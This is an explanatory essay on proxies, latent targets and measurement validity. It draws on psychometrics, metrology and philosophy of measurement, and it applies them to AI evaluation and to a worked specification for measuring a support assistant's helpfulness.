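# Identifying what a proxy measures: latent targets and the validity of metrics

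## What a proxy, a target and validity are

A proxy is an observable quantity that people use in place of one that is hard or impossible to observe. Schools use exam marks in place of ability, and AI developers use benchmark scores in place of reasoning skill. The quantity a proxy stands for is its target. Validity concerns whether the proxy supports conclusions about the target. Psychologists developed much of the vocabulary for discussing validity while arguing about what mental tests measure.

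*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at .50 the two quantities share a quarter of their variance.) Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs the correlation and a description of the experiment and the sample. It would make no sense to ask this person whether the correlation has another interpretation, because they have not interpreted it.

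The claim that X measures anxiety proneness could be wrong. X might instead measure academic aspiration, if the students who most want to do well are the ones who sweat at news of failure. The two interpretations lead to different predictions. If the experimenter threatened the students with a loss of money, anxious students should still sweat, but academic aspiration would give students no particular reason to.

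Cronbach and Meehl then add more imagined results. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency caused by painful electric shocks, and .68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing test. Mean scores fall across four diagnostic groups, in the order anxiety state, reactive depression, "normal" and psychopathic personality. A theory of anxiety can plausibly explain all of these results. Academic aspiration does not explain why high scorers seem tense to the people they live with, or think less efficiently under shock. Sweating at the threat of failing psychology also correlates .60 with sweating at the threat of failing mathematics, which shows that the reaction is not specific to one course. This does little to help decide between the two interpretations, since an ambitious student would dread both failures.

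The strongest evidence against the rival reading, that X measures academic aspiration, is that X has almost no relation to social class, vocational aim or value-orientation. Academic aspiration ought to correlate with at least some of these, so Cronbach and Meehl think it "fairly safe" to reject that reading. They are confident in the anxiety reading only if the current theory of anxiety accommodates the correlations that appeared and predicts none that failed to appear. If that theory held that poverty makes people anxious, the missing correlation with social class would count against the anxiety reading too.

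A tester who uses X only to predict behaviour already known to correlate with it doesn't need to know what X measures. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor usually has to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has correlated X with anything. The counsellor then needs to know what X measures. If X measures anxiety, the counsellor can draw on what else psychologists have learned about anxiety.

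### Constructs, indicators and measurement models

Anxiety proneness is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl define as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Many targets are constructs, but a researcher might also use a proxy for an ordinary quantity that is tedious to record, such as a household's spending last year.

An indicator is an observed variable from which researchers infer a latent variable, the unobserved variable that represents the target in a statistical model. The measurement model states the assumptions that connect them. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on tests of language software, gives a small example with two thermometers. Temperature, in the sense of the average kinetic energy of a substance's molecules, is the latent variable τ, and the readings x₁ and x₂ are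 its indicators:

x₁ = w₁τ + ε₁

x₂ = w₂τ + ε₂

Each weight w is how strongly a reading responds to temperature, and each error ε is everything else that affects the reading. The model assumes that the readings are linear in temperature and that the two errors are independent. Either assumption can fail. For example, two thermometers on the same sunny wall share an error, so their close agreement makes them seem to measure air temperature better than they do.

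People who use a proxy rely on a measurement model, even if they never write it down. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) shows this with income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. Several models are possible, and we can't tell from the income figure alone which is right. The simplest sets status equal to income, s = i, so an income of 16, in whatever units, means a status of 16. If the model is instead i = 4s², the same income means a status of 2. A third model treats income as status plus random variation, so an income of 16 gives only a range of likely values for status.

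### Readings and outcomes

Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate words for what an instrument shows and what a person concludes from it. JCGM's *4.1 indication*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines an indication, or reading, as a value that a measuring instrument or system provides. A note to the entry adds that the reading need not be the same kind of quantity as the measurand, the quantity the user intends to measure. For instance, a mercury thermometer shows a length, but the user wants to measure temperature.

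The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* distinguishes readings from measurement outcomes. Readings are states of the instrument, such as digits on a display or marks on a multiple-choice questionnaire. A measurement outcome is a claim about the object being measured, usually with a unit and an uncertainty, for example, that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%.

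Deriving an outcome from a reading requires assumptions about the object, the instrument and the surroundings. A surveyor has to correct a length for the measuring rod's expansion in the heat, and anyone who averages repeated readings has to assume something about how the noise behaves. Two people who model the same process differently can therefore correctly derive different outcomes from identical readings.

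Britain's Universal Credit benefits system shows the harm a bad model can cause. Jacobs and Wallach take the case from a report by Human Rights Watch. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month window, starting when they submitted a claim. Suppose a monthly wage of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and the next on 29 April. Both could fall inside one window, and the system would then record a monthly income of £2,000 and cut the benefit. The £2,000 would be an accurate total of the deposits, but a model that allowed for the timing of paydays would have turned the same deposits into an income of £1,000 a month.

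Test scores work the same way. The number of correct answers is a reading, and a level of English comprehension is an outcome. Psychometricians often infer the outcome from the reading with a model that relates the chance of a correct answer to the person's ability and the question's difficulty, so that the same number of correct answers indicates more ability on a harder test. *Measurement in Science* points out that good statistical fit does not determine what a questionnaire measures, so such a model can fit the answers very well without establishing what the "ability" in it is.

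### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree when the thing measured has not changed. In classical test theory, an observed score is a "true score" plus error, X = T + E (summarised in Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*). Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, σ²(T)/σ²(X). The name "true score" is misleading, because T is the steady part of a person's score and need not be the target. For example, if a bathroom scale always adds three kilograms, its readings are consistent but T is three kilograms too high.

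Poor reliability is often the easiest fault to notice. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, whose effectiveness was scored by a statistical model at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the scores probably reflected something else. They also suggest that the developers of Universal Credit could have found the fault in their income measure by checking whether a claimant's measured income depended on the day the window opened. However, a measurement may also change because the target itself has changed.

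Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores agree with another measure the tester cares about, called the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl call it predictive when the criterion is measured after the test, and concurrent when both are measured at about the same time. An employer may use a block test because it predicts something useful, even with no interest in whether workers can manipulate blocks. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats predictive validity as whether an evaluation score predicts performance in deployment.

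The weakness of this approach is that the criterion may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the thermometer's first criterion was human touch, since mercury expanded in things that felt hot. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch, gave regular results such as stable melting points, and eventually had a physical theory behind it. People no longer use touch to check thermometers. Similarly, researchers first used teachers' judgments to evaluate intelligence tests, and later treated those judgments as one more thing to explain.

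To establish content validity, the tester defines a universe of tasks, such as the arithmetic in a school curriculum, and shows that the test samples it properly. This works as long as everyone accepts that those tasks are what they want to measure.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a given construct. Cronbach and Meehl held that testers must investigate it whenever no criterion or universe of content fully defines the quality being measured, as was the case with test X. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, broadened construct validity to include the other kinds, treating evidence about content and criteria as part of the case for what a score means. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation of the scores and not to the test, so the same test can support one conclusion well and another badly.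 Some theorists reject this view and hold that validity depends on whether the attribute exists and causes the scores.

In current AI evaluation, a measure can easily be reliable without having construct validity. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examines ways of scoring AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks: a benchmark's own score, the verdict of a second language model used as a judge, and checks on the record of what the agent did. Earlier work had treated these as interchangeable proxies for a single "success". But an agent can handle a customer's request while breaking company policy, or follow the policy and still commit to an action at the wrong moment. A judge that gives the same verdict every time may be measuring only one of task completion, policy compliance and timing.

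### Under-representation and irrelevant variance

Messick names two major threats to construct validity and thinks both operate in every assessment. One is construct under-representation, which means that the measure leaves out part of the construct. For example, if the construct is the quality of an agent's work, a benchmark under-represents it by checking only whether the agent completed the task and ignoring whether it followed policy.

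Construct-irrelevant variance means that the measure is too broad, so scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick includes reliable variance here, which does not show up as inconsistency and does not average out over a longer test. Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Weak readers will score below their knowledge of history if a history test is written in needlessly difficult prose, and anyone who already knows the passage in a reading-comprehension test will score too high.

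Peh and colleagues describe a strong new form of the second problem. They are designing tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, so candidates must be allowed to use one. A candidate who pastes in the task and hands back the reply may score as well as a skilled user, in which case the score measures the AI. In about 700 simulated runs, they found that a current model working alone overcame many of the usual ways of making a task hard. A large part of their design is therefore screening out tasks the AI can complete by itself. In their grading tests, one in 155 of those who only copied and pasted reached the passing standard.

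Both threats can affect a single study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) considers trials of whether AI tools improve human skill. The outcome measure may cover only the part of the work that the tool makes easier, and the tool may also raise scores by making answers longer or more fluent. Higher scores in such a trial are weak evidence that anyone became more capable.

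What counts as irrelevant variance depends on the claim, so we can't separate it from relevant variance until we have specified the target. Messick notes that the reading demands of a knowledge test are no longer a contaminant if an examiner wants to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge. Similarly, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a measure of mathematical knowledge, but American curriculum standards included it in a broader construct called "mathematical power".

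### Two other meanings of "target"

*'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities, gives a popular form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Here "target" means an objective. Strathern's example was the 2.1, an upper-second-class result. The more universities expect it of everyone, the less it distinguishes one student from another. In measurement terms, the exam result is the proxy and the student's attainment is the target, so the slogan describes a proxy becoming an objective.

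In machine learning, a target variable is the label that a model learns to predict from its inputs. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, point out that this label is often itself a proxy. For example, a hospital looking for the patients who most need care may train a model to predict what each patient's care will cost. Cost is the target variable, need is the target, and the training objective is to reduce the error in predicted cost. Jacobs and Wallach explain that cost reflects a patient's access to care as well as their health, so two equally ill people can have very different costs. Even a model that predicted those costs exactly would misjudge their needs.

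Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose such labels. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive accuracy, and one used a set threshold to decide whether a project should go ahead. They were more flexible about validity and would accept a flawed label if it kept the model simple or spared them from collecting new data. They thought about whether their labels captured what they cared about, mostly without the formal vocabulary, but they had no single number for validity as they did for accuracy. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through their professional networks.

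## Writing down the target before choosing a measure

Two groups who want to measure a model's mathematical ability can need different measures. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) give the example of software engineers, who might want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, and cognitive scientists, who might want to compare its mathematics with human thinking. The engineers could use a test that resembles their application and marks only the final answers. The cognitive scientists would also need to see which problems the model gets wrong, and how.

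Anyone specifying a target should therefore begin with the decision the number will be used for, including who will act on it and what they would do differently if it were higher or lower. The decision helps settle both what the target is and how precise the measurement has to be. Metrologists use the term "target uncertainty" for the largest uncertainty that the intended use allows, where "target" means a goal for precision. Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023), in the second edition of *Measurement Across the Sciences*, point out that the same results may be good enough for one purpose and too poor for another, so a cheap instrument is sometimes the right choice.

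### From a broad concept to a score

The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out a framework for getting from an idea to a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt it to generative AI. It has four levels:

- The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word such as "democracy" or "helpfulness".
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition for one particular use. It includes an account of how the concept connects to things that someone can observe.
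- The measurement instrument is the set of procedures that produce the scores, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the scores.

Wallach and colleagues give the example of a team that wants to measure how much of a language model's output demeans social groups. The background concept includes every social group and every sense of "demeaning". The team might narrow the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might also use a definition of "demeaning" from earlier research, covering dehumanising or offensive associations and threats to people's sense of security or dignity.

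That definition is still too broad to count instances of. The team therefore turns to specific linguistic patterns that researchers have identified in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics. For instance, a text may equate a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or call for its members to be treated like animals. Each pattern becomes an indicator, whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. The team adds up these counts to get the extent of demeaning text. This treats every pattern as equally demeaning, which people might dispute. The concept is now fully systematised, but the team has not yet decided who will do the counting.

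To build the instrument, the team must choose annotators. Sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. The team also needs guidelines that define each pattern with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study to show where annotators disagree. Finally, the team decides which outputs to score. Social scientists often start with a fixed set of documents, but a generative model can produce endless text, so the team must specify a population of outputs and how to sample from it.

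Each step can introduce different errors. While narrowing the concept, the team may leave out something that belongs in it. In the example, the patterns might not cover common slurs. This is called construct under-representation, and careful annotation cannot correct it. While building the instrument, the team may write guidelines that depart from the definition, so that annotators count, say, a news report that quotes an insult. If the team samples only the model's replies to polite questions, it will learn little about the model's replies to hostile ones, even if the count is accurate.

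Adcock and Collier wanted researchers to keep disputes about concepts separate from disputes about measurement. Suppose an index gives Mexico in the 1990s a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy, and a critic objects. If the critic thinks the coders misapplied the index's definition, more careful coding could settle the dispute. But recoding would not help if the critic thinks that a definition based on electoral procedures wrongly ignores social and economic equality.

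A written definition also lets more people take part in the argument. Wallach and colleagues point out that policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities may find it hard to engage with a classifier or a scoring rule, but they can say whether a definition leaves out something that matters to them. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), observes that machine-learning researchers often seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. It discusses two benchmarks that gave crowdworkers only high-level definitions, so the crowdworkers had to fill in the rest from their own understanding and may have contradicted one another.

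AI has made it more important to write the definition first. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, describes how a researcher can ask a model to draft many rubrics for a concept such as economic policy uncertainty. Each rubric may be plausible but define the concept's boundary slightly differently. A model can then cheaply apply all of them to a huge collection of newspaper articles, and the results may support different conclusions. Economists had a similar problem in the 1990s, when cheap computing let them run thousands or millions of versions of a regression. Researchers who see the results before choosing a rubric can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

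Dell and Rambachan separate uncertainty about what the concept should mean from uncertainty about how accurately a procedure applies the chosen meaning. Statistical methods are much better developed for the second kind. For example, researchers can have people label a random sample of the articles and use those labels to correct for a model's mistakes, even if the mistakes are badly biased. But the people apply the same rubric as the model, so their labels can't show whether the rubric describes the wrong concept. Dell and Rambachan think that judgment still depends on theory and knowledge of the subject.

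### The measurand and what its definition leaves open

Metrologists do the same by defining the measurand, the quantity they intend to measure. A full definition specifies the object, the attribute, the conditions and the time. "The temperature of the water in the tank" specifies an object and an attribute, but omits the time, the pressure and the part of the tank.

Mari and colleagues distinguish the intended property, or measurand, from the effective property, which is what the instrument responds to. A thermometer in a tank responds to the water around its bulb, so someone who wants the temperature of the whole tank has to assume that the water is equally warm throughout or allow for the differences. A reading test is meant to show how well a student understands a text in good conditions. If the student takes it in a noisy room, the effective property is comprehension amid noise, and the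 score will probably be too low.

Their main illustration is a sheet of material whose thickness varies slightly from point to point. They consider four ways to define its thickness:

- "The thickness of the sheet", with nothing further, will do for many everyday decisions, but it leaves open where to measure and in what conditions.
- "Whatever thickness the instrument meets when someone applies it" leaves nothing open, because the intended and effective properties are the same by definition. However, the result tells us nothing about the sheet at any other place or time.
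- "The average thickness over the entire sheet, in stated conditions" gives a result that other people can use. It requires readings at many points, and some doubt remains about the parts that nobody sampled.
- "The thickness at a stated point, in stated conditions" is the most specific. What remains open is exactly where the point is, and any condition that the definition fails to mention.

The best definition depends on the decision. A buyer who pays for the sheet by volume needs the average thickness, while one who has to slide it into a slot needs the greatest thickness, which is not on the list.

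Definitional uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from whatever the definition of a measurand leaves open, and it sets a lower limit on the uncertainty of any measurement of that measurand. Suppose the thickness of the sheet ranges from 1.00 to 1.04 mm. Any figure in that range is a correct answer to a request for just "the thickness", so a gauge accurate to 0.001 mm is a waste of money. The ambiguity doesn't matter if the decision only requires the thickness to within 0.1 mm. If the decision requires it to within 0.01 mm, the buyer needs a more specific definition before a better gauge. Mari and colleagues conclude that a measurement's uncertainty should be above the definitional uncertainty, since extra precision is wasted, and below the target uncertainty, since a less precise result is useless.

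In psychology and education, definitions usually leave much more open. A definition of reading comprehension may leave unclear whether it includes reading speed, whether the reader may look things up online, or whether a blind person who uses text-to-speech software is reading. Mari and colleagues know of no generally applicable way to quantify definitional uncertainty. For a metric that people or models score with a rubric, one rough method is to write out several interpretations that the definition allows, score the same cases under each, and see how much the result changes. AI scoring is cheap enough to make this practical. The method will usually underestimate the uncertainty because it covers only the ambiguities that somebody noticed.

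### When the target is an outcome that did not happen

Some targets are hard to specify because they concern what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) gives an example from 1995, when researchers used machine learning to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. One of the researchers, Rich Caruana, trained a neural network on records of which patients had died. It predicted deaths well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 is no better than chance.

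A rule-based algorithm trained on the same records then produced the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors said this was probably because they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, knowing that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, and the aggressive treatment there lowered the death rate. The neural network had therefore rated people with asthma as low-risk. A hospital that used it to decide on admissions would have given them lower priority and taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

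There was no reason to think that anyone had miscounted the deaths. But the data reflected the care that patients actually received, and doctors wanted to know who would be most likely to die if all patients received the same care. Tal calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias, the difference between the target as decision makers define it and the quantity that the data would represent even if they were free of errors. It can arise even when the target and the data concern the same kind of quantity, as here, so it is a broader problem than using an obvious stand-in, such as the cost of care for the severity of illness.

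Some made-up figures show why more data would not help. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and the other 10% receive ordinary care, where 25% of them die. The death rate in the records is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%.

Suppose also that patients without asthma all receive ordinary care and 11% of them die. A model that learns from these records will correctly predict a death rate of 7% for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest. If everyone received ordinary care, the rates would be 25% and 11%, so patients with asthma would have the higher rate.

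If the hospital collects ten times as many records, it will get a more precise estimate of the 7%. If it checks every death certificate, the figure will still be 7%, because the certificates were right. Tal distinguishes target specification bias from errors caused by recording mistakes, inaccurate diagnostic tests, or unrepresentative samples. A hospital could eliminate all of these errors and still have the wrong target. It also could not ethically collect the data it would like to have, because that would mean withholding intensive care from people with asthma.

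Tal thinks medicine can learn from timekeeping. The official definition of the second is the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom. The definition assumes that the atom is free from heat radiation, magnetic and gravitational fields, and interactions with other atoms. No laboratory can meet these conditions, so metrologists work out how far each atomic clock departs from them. For example, they run the clock with different densities of caesium atoms, use theory and statistics to predict its frequency at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that prediction in the clock's uncertainty.

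A hospital can likewise write down what should be equal in its imagined comparison, then investigate how actual care differed. In the made-up example, it could look at the patients with asthma who received ordinary care, 25% of whom died. That figure applies to those who received intensive care only if the two groups were otherwise alike. If doctors kept the mildest cases out of intensive care, the risk for the other patients under ordinary care would be above 25%. To judge this, the hospital needs to know how doctors chose, which it can't learn from more records of who died.

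The specification must also identify the hypothetical circumstances to compare. Doctors may want to compare patients' prospects under one treatment, under another, and under none. The comparison should also keep some differences between patients. Tal notes that it would make little sense to allocate care to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. If patients, doctors, insurers and administrators want different comparisons, they need to discuss what the prediction is for.

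### Defining something that nobody yet understands

One objection to defining the target first is that people often need measurements to understand a target well enough to define it properly. If so, a definition belongs at the end of an investigation.

Philosophers call a general form of this difficulty the problem of coordination. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, uses mass as an example. Physicists need a reliable way to measure mass before they can test a theory of mass. But to find out whether a method is reliable, they need to know how mass relates to other quantities such as force and motion, which is what the theory describes.

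Some thinkers tried to escape the circle by stipulating what a quantity is. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining a quantity by the operation that measures it. Strictly, then, a ruler and a timed electromagnetic pulse measure two different quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". One objection is that this makes every method reliable by definition, so nobody could discover that a method was poor. Ernst Mach had earlier considered which fluid to use in a thermometer. Fluids expand at different rates as they warm, so thermometers with different fluids can disagree even if their makers matched them at the freezing and boiling points of water. Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard.

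The history of temperature suggests a better answer. In Tal's summary, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang argues that scientists developed the concept of temperature and the means of measuring it together. The first criterion was touch, which ordered things from hot to cold only crudely and ambiguously. Thermoscopes, which showed changes in warmth without a numerical scale, made the ordering more dependable, and thermometers made it more precise. Better instruments let physicists test their theories more strictly, and the theories in turn helped them improve the instruments. Eventually kinetic theory connected temperature with the motion of molecules. Chang calls each round of this process an "epistemic iteration".

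The early investigators had a rough definition of temperature and were willing to change it, but not in whatever way they pleased. One of several constraints was continuity, which meant that each new standard had to match most of the judgments people already made. An instrument that showed boiling water as colder than ice would not have counted as measuring temperature. But a new standard could also correct some of those judgments. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, which is a good reason to trust a thermometer over touch.

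Another constraint was reproducibility. In the mid-nineteenth century, scientists chose the expansion of air as their standard for temperature. Tal reports that they based the choice on detailed experiments, which showed that thermometers filled with some fluids gave more reproducible results than others. The experiments could have favoured a different fluid, although Mach's view makes such a choice look like mere convenience. Scientists could run this kind of test without knowing the true temperature, because they only had to check whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Agreement alone would be weak evidence, since instruments can share an error, but it counted for more alongside theories whose predictions could fail and continuity with earlier standards.

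Tal doubts that the same process can settle what a questionnaire about well-being or quality of life should measure. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that such measures raise ethical questions as well as questions of stability. Even if several questionnaires agreed closely, people could reasonably object that they all rested on a poor idea of a good life. Whether there is a single real quantity for them to measure is a separate problem. The philosopher Leah McClimans adds that uniform questions are not always desirable, since open-ended ones can bring out more relevant information.

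People outside physics have still sometimes improved a definition in response to evidence. Mari and colleagues describe how nineteenth-century schools tested reading by having pupils read a text aloud and often recite parts of it from memory. Teachers realised that pupils could do this without understanding the text. Test makers then introduced silent reading with questions about the content, and so replaced one implicit definition of reading ability with another. They had nothing like kinetic theory to guide them, but they had clear examples of pupils who passed the test without understanding what they read.

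A team with a poorly understood target can therefore write a provisional definition and expect to revise it. It should record a reason for each revision that it would accept whether the revision raised or lowered the score. It should also score some old cases under both versions, so that nobody mistakes a change of definition for a change in the thing measured. Similarly, according to Tal, when timekeepers moved to atomic clocks, they designed the new timescale to be compatible with the older astronomical ones.

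If a concept is too unclear even for a provisional definition, Dell and Rambachan suggest that exploring the data first may be better. They describe a study in which researchers used defendants' mug shots to predict whether judges would detain them before trial. Known facial features left much of the predictive signal unexplained. The researchers' procedure suggested two other features, whether the defendant looked "well-groomed" and whether they looked "heavy-faced", and both held up in data that the procedure had not used. Measuring how common well-groomed defendants are would still require a definition of "well-groomed".

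### A worked specification: the helpfulness of a support assistant

Suppose a broadband company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' billing questions. Managers want to know how helpful it is so they can decide whether every billing enquiry should start with it instead of a human agent. A first draft of the specification might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Start all billing enquiries with the assistant if this raises the share that are resolved by at least 5 percentage points |
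| Background concept | Helpfulness, which could include accuracy, speed, politeness, saved effort and satisfaction |
| Systematised definition | An enquiry is resolved if the customer has no need to contact the company about the same charge again within seven days |
| Object | The current version of the assistant, with its present help documents and access to accounts |
| Attribute | The gain in the share of enquiries resolved |
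| Conditions | All customers who open a billing enquiry in English on the website or app, with normal staffing |
| Time | Enquiries that customers open in May, with outcomes seven days later |
| Comparison | What would have happened if the same customers had started with a human agent |
| Instrument | Auditors read the conversation and the account history, and mark each enquiry as resolved or unresolved under written guidelines |
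| Sample | 4,000 enquiries from each route, after the company has assigned customers to routes at random |
| Precision needed | A margin of error of about 2 percentage points |
| Left out on purpose | Politeness and satisfaction, which the company will track separately |
| Still vague | Whether an enquiry is resolved if the customer leaves halfway through and never returns |

The specification includes the comparison because some customers would have solved their problem anyway, and the assistant's resolution rate would count those cases as successes. That rate would also be misleading if easy questions usually went to the assistant and hard ones to human agents, for the same reason that the pneumonia records were misleading. Unlike the hospital, the company can reasonably assign people at random, since starting with either route is unlikely to seriously harm a customer. No customer takes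 both routes, but the difference between the two groups estimates the gain the managers want to know.

The specification also helps the managers judge measures that are easier to collect. The company might already have thumbs-up ratings, for example, but only some customers give them, and a customer may approve of a friendly answer that turns out to be wrong. The managers can now ask how well the ratings track resolved enquiries, which is a more definite question than whether they track helpfulness.

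The vague entry could change the decision. Suppose that, in a small pilot, the auditors find that 64% of enquiries are clearly resolved when customers start with the assistant, and 62% when they start with a human agent. A further 15% of customers leave the assistant halfway through and never return, compared with 8% of those who start with an agent. If these customers count as unresolved, the gain is 2 points, and the company should keep the present system. If they count as resolved because they did not contact the company again, the rates are 79% and 70%, so the gain is 9 points and the assistant should go first.

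A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but would leave these two answers seven points apart. To settle the definition, the managers have to go back to what they want from the change. If they want customers to end up with correct bills that they understand, silence is not enough. They should rewrite the definition before the full trial, so that an enquiry is resolved only if the company has corrected the charge or correctly explained it to the customer.

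## Deciding what kind of thing the target is

Two people can agree on every entry in a specification and still disagree about what kind of thing they are measuring. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh show that the statement "IQ scores measure intelligence" can be false, trivially true or testable, depending on the theory of measurement behind it.

Whether IQ tests measure intelligence depends on the theory of measurement. On one theory, measuring means assigning numbers that preserve relations people can observe. IQ scores don't meet this requirement, because two people with different patterns of answers can get the same score, so the claim that IQ tests measure intelligence is false. On another theory, a person's intelligence is the average score they would get if they could take the test repeatedly with no memory of it. The claim is then true by definition, and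 every other test measures its own average just as well. On a third theory, intelligence is a latent variable. The claim is true if expected scores rise with intelligence and, among people of equal intelligence, don't vary systematically with anything else.

The three psychologists concluded that neither logic nor evidence forces anyone to choose a particular theory. Borsboom later abandoned that conclusion and argued that measurement makes sense only if the target is a real attribute that affects the scores.

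### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Anything else that changes a score is a source of error.

In his 2003 dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom explains why a correlation is not enough to show that an instrument measures an attribute. Height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, but a scale does not measure height. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the power and distance of the discharge, but a microphone measures only the loudness. Measurement also doesn't require a correlation. A perfect metre stick gives correct lengths for a box of identical rods, even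 though its readings cannot correlate with lengths that do not vary.

The causal account also explains how a measurement can be wrong. Suppose a test ranks John above Jane in intelligence. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden point out in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that this ranking can be wrong only if John and Jane have a true order.

Borsboom treats validity as a yes-or-no matter that depends on whether differences in the attribute cause differences in scores. How well a test measures the attribute is a separate question, which involves reliability and bias. Oddly, this definition makes a history test written in difficult prose a valid measure of reading ability, because differences in reading ability cause differences in scores. It would be a very poor measure, since knowledge of history would also affect the scores. Anyone who adopts the definition therefore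 still has to find out how much of the variation in scores comes from the attribute.

A common objection is that psychological attributes cannot cause answers. Saying that Einstein solved a problem because he was intelligent may only redescribe what he did. Borsboom and colleagues reply that the causal claim needs to hold only for differences between people. Data from many people can support the claim that someone less intelligent, tested in Einstein's place, would have scored lower, but they do not show that intelligence is a force at work inside Einstein. A model can fit the differences between people in a population and still fail to describe most of them individually.

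"Taller" means the same thing whether we change one person's height or compare two people, because platform shoes let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody has shown this for "more intelligent". The reply therefore preserves the causal definition but limits what we can learn from a valid test. A test might correctly rank applicants by intelligence without showing how any of them thinks or what would help one of them improve. Likewise, a variable that accounts for the differences among fifty language models need not correspond to anything inside any one of them.

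### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl hold that saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect constructs with one another, and at least some must involve things people can observe. A test has construct validity to the degree that its results fit the network's predictions. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the design of the experiment may be wrong.

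One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples is the Pd scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Psychologists developed the scale using hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personalities. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, students whose classmates judged them least responsible, and professional actors. Supervisors saw high-scoring nurses as "not shy" and unafraid of mental patients. It's hard to write one description of behaviour that covers both the hunters and the actors, so no single criterion can serve as the target. But Cronbach and Meehl say any clinician who knew the questionnaire could have guessed these results, because a rough theory of the personality type connects them. A sceptic would want the clinicians to write down their guesses beforehand, since a loose theory can seem to explain almost anything afterwards.

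If the network gives a construct its meaning, people with different networks have different constructs. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assaults on others, and another also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence could convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't.

Borsboom objects that a test's fit with a theoretical network does not show that the test measures anything. Suppose that, under some theory, intelligent people have more general knowledge and commit fewer crimes. A test correlates .5 with a knowledge test and −.4 with months spent in prison, as the theory predicts. However, years of schooling might show the same pattern, so the match does not establish which attribute the test measures, or even that there is one. Someone who defined validity by the match could say, without contradiction,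 that a test measures attitudes to nuclear energy and that attitudes do not exist. The laws of physics may be precise enough to leave only one candidate, but those of psychology are so vague that Borsboom calls them "nomological sketchwork".

Cronbach and Meehl accepted that the networks were vague. They wrote that psychologists could not yet say precisely what anxiety is, but would be able to when they knew all the laws involving it. Michael Kane makes a stronger reply in *In Praise of Pluralism* (2006). He is willing to say that an attribute causes the scores, but a tester who wants to use this claim to predict how people will do on other tasks has to support the prediction with experiments and theory. Psychologists already call this work construct validation, and they would still have to do it if validity were redefined.

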